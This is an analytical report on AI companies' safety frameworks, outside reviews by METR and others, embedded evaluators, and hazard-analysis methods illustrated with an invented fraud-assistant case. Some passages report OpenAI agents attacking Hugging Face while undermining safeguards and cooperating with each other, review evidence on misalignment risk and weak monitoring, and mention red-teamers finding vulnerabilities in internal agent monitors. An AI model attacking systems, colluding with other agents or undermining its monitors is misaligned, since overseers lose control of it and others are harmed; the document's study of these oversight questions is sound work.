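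A minor breach at Anthropic shows the value of a precise rule. The company's first policy required it to test its models every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its latest tests had been three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. The omission seems more serious, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. But the delay was easier to establish because the policy set a deadline, which a promise to test "as appropriate" would not have done.

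Companies can also weaken a commitment by rewriting it. An outsider who sees only the new text can't easily tell whether the company changed the rule because it learned something or because the old rule was inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues therefore want companies to publish a log of changes with reasons. During the study, xAI and Google DeepMind both softened commitments without clear justification.

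Anthropic does keep a public log and publishes marked-up copies of most new versions. In May 2025, for example, it narrowed the security standard that goes with its level 3 safeguards. The standard already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a "minor revision", a description readers can question only because Anthropic recorded the change. The description is debatable because Anthropic activated level 3 the same month and employees are among the people best placed to steal a model.

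### The companies' case for discretion

Anthropic drew a different lesson from its late tests. It said the extra three days had let its staff do better work, and it lengthened the testing interval to six months to avoid rushing. It had also replaced some tests named in its policy with ones it considered stronger, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It concluded from these cases that it needed more flexibility as well as a better way to track its own compliance.

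The argument for discretion is reasonable. Companies are writing rules for models that do not exist yet, and a test that looks sensible today may be useless in a year. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic when the science is uncertain. Leaders also need to act quickly in an emergency. If OpenAI discovered that a model was attacking somebody's computers, its executives should not have to wait for the Safety Advisory Group to meet.

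But these arguments don't support every kind of discretion. An emergency can justify letting executives stop a model without consulting anyone, but much less often justifies letting them release one. A company could let its staff be stricter than the rules, and require written reasons and the board's agreement before anyone is more lenient. Companies would keep most of the flexibility they say they need. They would lose the freedom to relax a safeguard without explaining why, which is the kind of discretion outsiders have most reason to worry about.

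### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face weeks earlier. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk.

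An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the reply to the article and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

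Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate subjects, and disagree only about whether a team still exists around them. Dividing the work this way makes it obvious whom to ask about biological risk, for example. The danger, as Constantin puts it, is that no single team holds the whole picture. The Hugging Face incident involved skill at cyberattacks, the undermining of safeguards and cooperation between agents, so a specialist in any one of these might have underestimated it. OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain sees the whole picture. Whether that is enough depends on how much time and staff Jain has to combine the specialists' findings, which OpenAI has not said.

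The dispute also shows how little the written framework settles. Stelling and colleagues had already given OpenAI 0% for a central risk function, even though nobody then doubted that the Preparedness team existed. They had found no commitment in the framework to keep such a team. OpenAI could therefore reorganise or even close it without breaking any commitment they had found.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

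Outside reviewers matter more when a company's internal checks are weak. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports in place of its old fixed rule. Since version 3.2 of its policy, in April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report. The Trust also approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for the company to pick a lenient one, and Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly.

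Anthropic included a review by its own model, Claude, in the August report's section on misalignment. Such a review may well catch errors in an argument, but it cannot provide independent evidence about whether models like Claude can be trusted.

METR has done most of the outside reviewing. Its *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. For its review of part of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) published an original and an updated version. It advised readers to use the original, which dealt with the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

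The October review concerned Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models improve. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

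The reviewers read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing a critical review, but readers might not have known if it had blocked or cut it.

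METR published its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on 5 November. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had more access this time, including to a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other internal data. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A second opinion is most useful on this kind of question because a company has an interest in judging that it has not crossed its own threshold.

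Most readers cannot check that opinion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger the assessment was meant to measure. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. But it also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

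Outsiders have found more concrete problems when they tested safeguards directly. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Both companies could then fix weaknesses that their own staff had missed.

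### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. The two companies have since carried out these promises quite differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more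 limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names four organisations, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI.
- METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run.
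- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to oversight. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes Goodfire's help but says the role looks much like contract work.

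The table compares Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI with those of METR's two autumn assessments of Anthropic.

| Assessment | Access | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October | The internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto it, and did not | Anthropic could cut anything, and cut nothing |
| METR on Anthropic, November | A private Risk Report and extensive internal data | METR shared its main conclusions freely | Anthropic could cut any non-public information, and cut most of the key evidence; METR could say so |
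| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports planned; OpenAI can ask for delays | OpenAI can ask for cuts to confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

Apollo Research also works under an unusual rule about what OpenAI employees tell its staff. Apollo cannot publish anything important it learns this way unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what its employees can reveal.

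Several safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's pledge (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees at all. Even Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with anyone the company has not approved in advance. None of the assessors can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

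The criticism of the limits on conversation seems right. Before the Hugging Face attack, an internal team had noticed some of the agents' activity, but its warning led to no action. An evaluator who could read staff messages might have seen the warning, while one who could examine only selected models and speak only to approved people would probably have needed to know what to ask. Mowshowitz notes, however, that OpenAI let assessors in voluntarily, and he considers the organisations credible and their questions worthwhile. He welcomes the programme but thinks it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

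### Whether METR can act as a check

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison and argues that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges notes that an accountant with such close relationships might have to withdraw from an audit.

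The objection about independence is fair, but METR's conduct so far counts against the strongest version of it. Two months after Gyges wrote, METR had called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate and suggested that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold. Money can also partly fix the staffing problem, and METR reported in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. A harder problem is that few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked with or studied alongside the people they would be evaluating.

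The objection about authority is the strongest of the three. A bank supervisor acts for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot ask the supervisor to leave. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If METR staff were embedded in the company with the fraud-capable assistant, they could report that monitoring had stopped only 70% of the mock campaigns, but they could not block the release.

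## Structured ways to search for hazards

A risk committee, an auditor or an embedded evaluator can only judge hazards that somebody has already found. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from other industries that AI companies could use to find and assess hazards. They compiled more than 100 techniques, starting with IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment techniques, and adding methods from four industries. They selected ten, which they acknowledged would be obvious to risk managers in other industries and would not be enough for AI.

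Koessler and Schuett left out two well-known methods, hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers developed to check hardware. They thought these methods might be too simple for catastrophes in which many technical, economic and political events interact. That is a good objection to using either method on a whole AI model. It is weaker for the procedures around a model, such as the steps staff follow to suspend a fraudster's account, because these are short and have a clear purpose.

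Koessler and Schuett also set aside methods for making sure that people perform routine tasks reliably, because in 2023 employees of AI companies did not seem to have any routine task that could lead to catastrophe if done badly. They recommended reconsidering this if employees began to oversee dangerous systems or their use. That has since happened at OpenAI, where staff now have a deadline for responding to monitoring alerts.

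The company with the fraud-capable assistant could use any of the methods below. As before, the details of the example are invented.

### Taxonomies and checklists

The easiest way to find a hazard is to look it up in a risk taxonomy, which sorts known risks into categories. Campos and colleagues suggest starting with a public one such as MIT's AI Risk Repository. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published a taxonomy in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with five categories: misuse and crime, unreliable information, failures of critical systems, effects on society and how people think, and catastrophic risks. The organisation counts misuse and crime among the most pressing.

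The company's staff would go through a taxonomy entry by entry and write down whether the assistant could cause each harm, and how. They would add the entries that apply to the hazard list and record a reason for leaving out each of the others. Campos and colleagues would let a company leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Under that standard, the company couldn't drop fraud just because banks already deal with it. But scientists agree about few of the risks of such a new technology, so the list of hazards to examine would become very long.

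A taxonomy with two dimensions can also point to risks that nobody has listed. Koessler and Schuett describe how researchers at Google DeepMind sorted published accounts of AI catastrophe by technical cause and by path to disaster, and found no account of some combinations. The fraud company could draw a similar table. The rows would be three stages of a scam (finding victims, winning their trust and taking the money), and the columns would be the assistant's three functions (writing, voice and web access). If known scams filled every box except the one for taking money through web access, staff could ask what might go there and realise that the assistant could fill in the forms to open bank accounts for stolen money.

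But the table has no column for how the criminal got access to the assistant, so filling it in will not lead anyone to think about that. Koessler and Schuett expect any taxonomy to miss something, and they recommend keeping at least two for catastrophic risks and updating them regularly, perhaps every three or six months. This is a lot of work; one Google DeepMind taxonomy of risks from language models had 23 authors.

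Companies can turn a taxonomy into a checklist of questions that employees answer at a fixed point, such as before a release. Each question can have a rule attached. The company in the fraud example might ask whether the assistant speaks any language that no reviewer understands, and switch off the voice function in that language if it does. Checklists let employees outside the risk team take part, but Koessler and Schuett warn that employees may fill them in superficially. Some questions are also too easy to pass. An engineer could truthfully answer yes to "Does monitoring cover the voice function?" even if the monitoring caught only one fraudulent call in a hundred.

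### Open-ended red teaming

Open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a model without a set list of risk categories, is a way to look for hazards that nobody has described yet. Campos and colleagues want both company staff and outsiders to do this, with enough time, expertise and access to the model, and they want companies to promise not to suppress what the outsiders find. One example they give of what testers might discover is long context, a model's capacity to take in a great deal of text at once. Analysts may have assumed that a model can help with biological weapons only if it learned the relevant knowledge in training, but with a long context, a user can supply that knowledge instead.

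The fraud company might invite a former police investigator, a call-centre manager and a debt adviser to spend two weeks with the assistant, with no instruction except to report anything that worries them. The debt adviser has seen swindlers return to past victims, so poses as a firm that recovers stolen money. The assistant writes a warm, patient script for persuading past victims to pay a fee in advance. Nobody at the company had thought of past victims as a separate group, and the monitoring team had focused on fake romances and investments.

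A discovery like this only helps if it changes something. Campos and colleagues propose sorting findings in stages, with more thorough study as the evidence grows that a finding is serious. The company could do it like this:

1. The tester records the prompts and the assistant's answers, so that someone else can repeat the result.
2. A second tester checks whether it also works in other languages and by voice.
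3. Analysts look for the causes, for example with a fishbone diagram (described below).
4. The risk owner adds fraud against past victims to the hazard list, and the analysts add it to the risk model.
5. The monitoring team includes this kind of fraud in its next set of mock campaigns.

The fourth step is the one that SaferAI found almost entirely missing from the twelve frameworks it scored.

Open-ended red teaming is hard to repeat because the results depend heavily on who takes part. Without the debt adviser, the company might have missed this fraud. The company can reduce this problem by assigning each tester particular functions, languages and types of victim, and recording what nobody covered. Testers who use the assistant through the company's own website also learn little about customers who get it some other way.

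### HAZOP

In a HAZOP, a small group examines a procedure one step at a time. A facilitator combines each step with a series of guidewords. Ziosi and colleagues give "no", "more" and "less" as examples, and engineers also use others, including "late" and "other than". For each guideword, the group asks what departure from the intended result it suggests, what could cause that departure and what would follow, and records the answers on a worksheet.

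Suppose the fraud company's group is a reviewer, an engineer from the monitoring team and someone from sales. They examine the step "monitoring flags an account and a reviewer suspends it", which is meant to stop a scammer before anyone pays.

| Guideword | What could happen | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Monitoring flags nothing | The scammer speaks a dialect that the software transcribes badly | The scam continues until victims complain |
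| More | Monitoring flags ten times as many accounts as reviewers can check | Holiday sales messages resemble scams | Reviewers clear flags without reading them |
| Less | The reviewer suspends one of a gang's twenty accounts | Nothing in the records links the accounts | The gang carries on with nineteen |
| Late | The reviewer suspends the account on Monday | Nobody reviews flags at weekends | Victims have already paid |
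| Other than | The reviewer suspends somebody other than the scammer | The scammer is using another customer's account | An honest customer loses access and the scammer moves on |

The engineer suggests the cause in the last row. Koessler and Schuett mention stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, as one way to get around a company's limits.

The person from sales then raises a worse case. The company also sells access to resellers, which build the assistant into their own products, and all of a reseller's customers reach it through one account. A scam that makes up 1% of that account's traffic hardly stands out. Even if monitoring flags the account, the reviewer can't tell which customer is responsible, and suspending the account would cut off thousands of honest people. The reviewer therefore asks a manager, who contacts the reseller and gets a reply a week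 later.

Nobody had put this route on the hazard list, and it changes the meaning of the company's test result. Monitoring had stopped 70% of 200 mock campaigns, but the testers had run every one of them from direct accounts. If a quarter of real campaigns go through resellers, and monitoring stops only 10% of those, the overall rate is:

0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 10% = 55%

Even perfect monitoring of direct accounts would raise this to only 77.5%, below the 80% target. To reach the target, the company has to deal with the resellers, for example by making them attach a separate code to each customer so that a reviewer can suspend one customer without suspending the others.

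Real frameworks may have the same gap. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many companies concentrate on what their models can do and look less systematically at how people access those models and what other systems the models connect to.

HAZOP works best when everyone agrees on what should happen, as they would for suspending a fraudster. It works less well for a step such as "the assistant answers the user", where almost anything could count as a departure. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar point about older methods in general, which engineers designed for systems with clear limits and predictable behaviour. HAZOP is also slow. Applying seven guidewords to a release procedure with 30 steps gives 210 combinations, which would take 35 hours at ten minutes each. The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is quicker, and combines "what if" questions with broader prompts such as timing or amount.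 It would suit a first pass, and the group could then save the full HAZOP for the steps that worried them most.

### Fishbone diagrams and failure mode and effects analysis

A group uses a fishbone diagram to work backwards from one unwanted event to its causes. They write the event at the head of a fish, draw a bone for each category of cause, and keep asking "why?" until the answers stop being useful. Koessler and Schuett give the example of a failed aircraft tyre. One bone is equipment, one cause on it is mismatched tyres, and the tyres are mismatched because someone replaced an old one with a newer version.

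The fraud company could put "fifty victims pay before monitoring stops a campaign" at the head, with four bones:

- People: the reviewer couldn't understand the calls. Why? The company hires reviewers for the languages most of its customers speak, and the scammers used another.
- Technology: monitoring found nothing suspicious in the calls. Why? To save money, the company transcribes only the first two minutes, and the scammers mention money later.
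- Procedure: a flagged account waited three days for review. Why? Reviewers take the oldest flag first, however much money is at stake.
- Management: nobody complained about the delay. Why? The team's bonus depends on how many flags it closes.

Each answer suggests a specific repair, and the group could finish in an afternoon. But they can easily overlook a cause if it belongs to a category that nobody drew. A fishbone diagram also can't show causes that reinforce each other in a loop. Suppose the company gets faster at suspending direct accounts, so scammers move to resellers. Flags on direct accounts fall, managers conclude that fraud is under control, and they cut reviewers. Koessler and Schuett still recommend the method because it is quick, but note that people who have thought about a problem for years may learn little from asking "why?" again.

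FMEA works in the opposite direction, from the parts of a system to the harm. Analysts list the parts, ask how each could fail and what would happen if it did, and note what might catch the failure. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces FMEA's use to military technology in the 1940s.

| Part | How it could fail | Effect | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Accepts a forged document | A banned scammer returns under a new name | Payment details that match the old account |
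| Call transcription | Drops sentences when the line is bad | Monitoring has only a harmless fragment to work on | Reviewers who listen to a sample of calls |
| Filter for scam scripts | Returns to a weaker setting after an update | The assistant writes scripts it should refuse | An automatic test after every update |
| Suspension tool | Blocks the website but not the phone line | The scammer carries on by voice | Nothing |

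The last row is the most useful because it shows that one safeguard has no backup. Otherwise, the company would probably have learned this from a victim.

Some teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a "risk priority number". This method can rank a catastrophic failure below a moderate one. A failure that scores 10 for severity, 1 for frequency and 9 for difficulty of detection gets 90, while one that scores 5 on all three gets 125, so a team that worked down the list in order would deal with the moderate failure first.

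FMEA has a more basic limitation for fraud because the harm may not require any failure. The voice function is dangerous because it works well. The company's staff and software can also each do their jobs correctly and still produce a bad result together. In the reseller case, monitoring correctly flagged the account and the reviewer had good reason not to cut off thousands of honest customers, but the scam continued.

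### STPA

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is meant for accidents of this kind. Its developers, Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, set it out in a 2018 handbook. They treat safety as a control problem: an accident can happen when a controller, whether a person or an automatic system, fails to keep a process within safe limits, even if nothing has broken. Koessler and Schuett take an example from the handbook, in which a plane lands, the automatic brakes don't slow it enough, and the crew doesn't brake by hand. One reason the automatic system might fail is that the measured wheel speed briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid system is working, which gives the software wrong information about the wheels.

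The use of STPA on frontier AI is recent, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) cites 2025 demonstrations on AI systems by Simon Mylius and Elif Ayvali. Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three less general systems: a program that warns doctors of blood infections in premature babies, an insulin pump that adjusts its own doses, and image generators for artists. They found that STPA's four steps worked for all three but needed some adaptation.

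The fraud company could apply the same four steps to its decision to approve the release. Suppose its improved monitoring now stops 82% of mock campaigns, and the testers again used only direct accounts.

#### Losses and hazards

Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, which in this example means people losing money to fraud. They then name the hazards. "Hazard" has a narrower meaning in STPA than elsewhere, and Barrett and colleagues, following the handbook, define it as a system state that will lead to a loss in some set of worst-case conditions. The company's hazard is that the public can use one of its assistants while monitoring stops fewer than 80% of fraud campaigns. Criminals are part of the worst-case conditions because the company can't control whether they exist. The analysts then turn the hazard into a rule that the public must never have access to an assistant while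 monitoring is below that threshold.

#### The control structure

Next, the analysts map who controls what, and what information comes back.

| Who is in control | What they control | What they can do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management risk committee | The release | Approve or refuse it | Test results |
| Head of product | The assistant and its monitoring | Release, restrict or withdraw them | Number of users and flags |
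| Reviewers | Direct customers' accounts | Suspend them | Flags from monitoring |
| Resellers | Their own customers' accounts | Suspend them | Complaints, which they don't pass on |

The last row already shows a problem, since no information about resellers' customers reaches the committee.

The person formally in charge may not be in control. In the hospital case, Rismani and colleagues noticed that if doctors had to follow the warning system, the software was effectively controlling them. Similarly, if reviewers at the fraud company had to suspend every account with a risk score above 90, the software would be making the decision, and its designers should answer for the mistakes.

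#### Unsafe control actions

The analysts then take each action on the map and ask how it could lead to the hazard. The handbook gives four possibilities: someone fails to take the action, takes it when it is dangerous, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops too soon. For the committee's approval, this gives:

| What the committee does | When this is unsafe | Why |
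|---|---|---|
| Withholds approval | The release includes better monitoring for an older, text-only assistant that is already on sale | The older assistant keeps its weak monitoring |
| Gives approval wrongly | The 82% result covers only direct accounts | With resellers included, monitoring stops about 64% |
| Gives approval too early | Resellers have agreed to attach customer codes but haven't started | Reviewers still can't suspend individual scammers |
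| Leaves approval standing too long | The company later lets the assistant make payments | A decision about one product now covers a more dangerous one |

The first row is easy to miss because refusing a release seems safe. Here, refusal would leave the victims of existing customers exposed. The committee could avoid this by approving the monitoring separately from the new assistant.

The second row shows how a committee can follow its own rule and still make the wrong decision. The rule requires 80%, and the report the committee receives gives 82%.

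The question about duration normally applies to continuous actions, such as braking. It also applies to approval, because permission to sell the assistant continues until someone withdraws it. Rismani and colleagues found a similar problem in their cases, where retraining, updates or wider use could outpace existing safeguards. They regard this problem as particular to AI, since analysts have usually applied STPA to systems whose abilities stay the same. The company could make approval expire after six months, or whenever the assistant gains a new function.

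#### Loss scenarios

Finally, the analysts ask why a sensible committee would take an unsafe action. For an approval given wrongly, they might find several reasons:

- The summary gives a single percentage without saying which customers it covers, so the committee has a false belief about the monitoring.
- Resellers hear about scams first and have no duty to tell the company.
- Under the committee's rules, silence counts as consent, and the chief risk officer is on holiday.
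- The sales team has announced a date, which leaves the risk specialists two days to read the results.

Rismani and colleagues found a real counterpart to the last of these in their study of image generators, where a safety filter could be badly designed because an analyst lacked enough time to review the data and set requirements before launch.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish unsafe actions from safe actions that aren't carried out properly, so a sound decision can also fail after it is made. For example, the committee might refuse the release while a reseller with trial access keeps selling the model.

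The analysts turn each scenario into a requirement for a particular person or committee. The head of product must state which customers a test covered, the head of sales must make resellers report scams within a day, and the committee must treat silence as refusal. This clear assignment is the main advantage of STPA for companies whose frameworks leave responsibility unclear. An investigator can later trace a fraud to whoever could have prevented it and find out what they knew.

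#### The cost of STPA

STPA takes far more effort than a fishbone diagram. For the insulin pump alone, the lead researcher in Rismani and colleagues' study met two specialists every month for eight months. For the image generators, the same researcher held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. A company could save some of this effort by reusing scenarios. SERC (2025), a US systems engineering research centre, did this for software that combines a language model with a document search. Its reusable scenarios include undetected bad output and a malicious user who succeeds in producing harmful content.

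The result depends on where the analysts draw the system's boundary. If the fraud company includes only its own staff and software, the analysts will leave out resellers and miss the main problem. Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds do the work and compare their lists. They also admit that a map of control and feedback captures some human relationships poorly. For example, it would be hard to show that a committee member approves the release because everyone likes the head of product.

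The inventors of STPA claim that it reveals more causes of accidents than other methods, but Koessler and Schuett note that this advantage is still contested and that STPA may reveal different causes rather than more. They advise companies to start with a simpler method and use STPA for complicated problems. The release decision seems to justify the extra effort, because it involves several people with conflicting interests and a mistake affects every user.

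### Which method suits which gap

Developers of products that use machine learning rarely adopt FMEA or STPA, according to Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025). A company that wanted to start could choose a method based on the weakness it most needs to fix.

| Weakness in the framework | Method | What the company needs to begin |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks are missing without a reason | Taxonomies | At least two lists from different sources |
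| Nobody looks for new kinds of risk | Open-ended red teaming | Testers with varied experience and access to the model |
| A safeguard looks good on paper but may not work in practice | HAZOP | A written procedure with a clear purpose |
| Surprising test results don't lead to changes | Fishbone diagrams | One specific event to explain |
| A safeguard may have no backup | FMEA | A list of the system's parts |
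| It is unclear who should stop a release, or on what information | STPA | Honest answers about who really decides |

Koessler and Schuett recommend using several methods, even where they overlap, and starting before a model is trained. They cite a 2023 survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment and 94% agreed that they should also do so before training.

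Starting early would also address the complaint that a thorough search delays releases. Campos and colleagues point out that a company can do most of its risk work before it has the final model, leaving mainly measurements and open-ended red teaming for afterward. The fraud company could have found the reseller problem months earlier, because the HAZOP needed only a description of how reviewers suspend accounts and a colleague from sales who knew who the customers were.

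Vague thresholds are the one major weakness these methods do little to fix. The HAZOP showed that the company couldn't reach its 80% target without dealing with resellers, but the company still needs a risk model to justify the target.

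## Scenario analysis and risk models

To decide how strong its safeguards need to be, a company needs more than an entry on a hazard list, such as "criminals could use the assistant for fraud". Analysts first turn the hazard into a risk scenario, a specific chain of events that ends in harm. They then turn the scenario into a risk model by estimating how likely each step is and how severe the harm would be. All the details and numbers in the fraud example are invented.

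### From a hazard to a scenario

A scenario needs an actor, the means they use, the path they follow, a safeguard that fails, and the resulting harm. The company's analysts might write this:

| Part | The company's scenario |
|---|---|
| Actor | A gang of twenty that already runs telephone scams |
| Means | The assistant's voice function and forged company documents |
| Path | The gang opens a business account, and the assistant calls retired people, wins their trust over several weeks and persuades them to move their savings |
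| Safeguard that fails | Monitoring doesn't connect the calls until most victims have paid |
| Harm | More than 50,000 people lose an average of $20,000 each, over $1 billion in total |

If one part of a scenario changes, a different safeguard may matter most. A lone amateur with a stolen credit card would probably fail the company's checks on new customers. A gang that can afford good forgeries might pass them, so the company would have to rely more on monitoring.

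AI companies' safety frameworks are often vague about the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve companies' frameworks as of April 2026, for cyberattacks and for CBRN weapons. One of the most precise is Magic's, which describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Other companies write "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining what they mean, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe attackers at all. These descriptions affect how companies should test their models. For example, whether a model should get five attempts at a task or a hundred depends on how much time and money the attacker has.

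Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers, 29 in all, which allow 12,500 combinations. The tiers for money and time draw on records of real attacks, including a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The taxonomy is mainly for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They most need to think about attackers before release, because they can't monitor or withdraw a model afterwards.

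One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate with little money who works alone for months in a university laboratory. This person already knows the biology, so evaluators should test whether a model helps with planning. The other is a group of five cybercriminals who have more money but know little about their target, so evaluators should test whether the model fills the gaps in their knowledge. Describing both attackers as "moderately capable" would hide this difference in what evaluators need to test.

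The tiers are hard to apply consistently. Zhang places the graduate in the second tier of AI skill, for people who run their own models, but the graduate has barely used AI beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the lowest tier. If the taxonomy's inventor can misapply it, two evaluators could easily describe the same attacker differently. The fraud company would also have to adapt the taxonomy, since it covers only cyberattacks and CBRN weapons.

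Companies publish even less about the rest of the chain. Meta's framework describes threat scenarios, and xAI lists steps an attacker would have to complete, but only in outline. Neither appears to have published a probability for any step. Outsiders can therefore see some of the scenarios that worry these companies, but not how likely the companies think they are.

### Event trees, fault trees and bow-ties

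An event tree starts from a first event and works forward, branching wherever a step could succeed or fail. Suppose the fraud company's analysts draw one before anyone has staged a mock campaign. They make four estimates for the coming year:

1. The chance that a capable group tries to use the assistant for large-scale fraud is 0.5.
2. If a group tries, the chance that it gets past the company's vetting is 0.4.
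3. If it gets past, the chance that the assistant makes its campaign effective at scale is 0.2.
4. If the campaign is effective, the chance that monitoring fails to stop it in time is 0.5.

The tree has five possible endings:

| How the year ends | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| No capable group tries | 0.5 | 50% |
| A group tries but fails the vetting | 0.5 × 0.6 | 30% |
| It passes, but the campaign stays small | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 16% |
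| The campaign is effective, but monitoring stops it in time | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 2% |
| Monitoring fails, and losses exceed $1 billion | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 2% |

A fault tree works in the opposite direction. Analysts put the unwanted outcome at the top and ask what would have to happen to cause it. They join causes with AND if the outcome needs all of them, and with OR if any one is enough. The billion-dollar loss needs all four steps, so those go under an AND. But a gang could get past the vetting in two ways, either with forged documents (0.25) or by buying access through a reseller (0.2), so those go under an OR. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

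0.25 + 0.2 − (0.25 × 0.2) = 0.4

The subtraction avoids double-counting the cases where both would work. The company can use the fault tree to see where the 0.4 comes from and what it would gain by closing the reseller route. Closing it would lower the second estimate to 0.25 and the yearly risk to 1.25%, which is still above the company's 1% tolerance.

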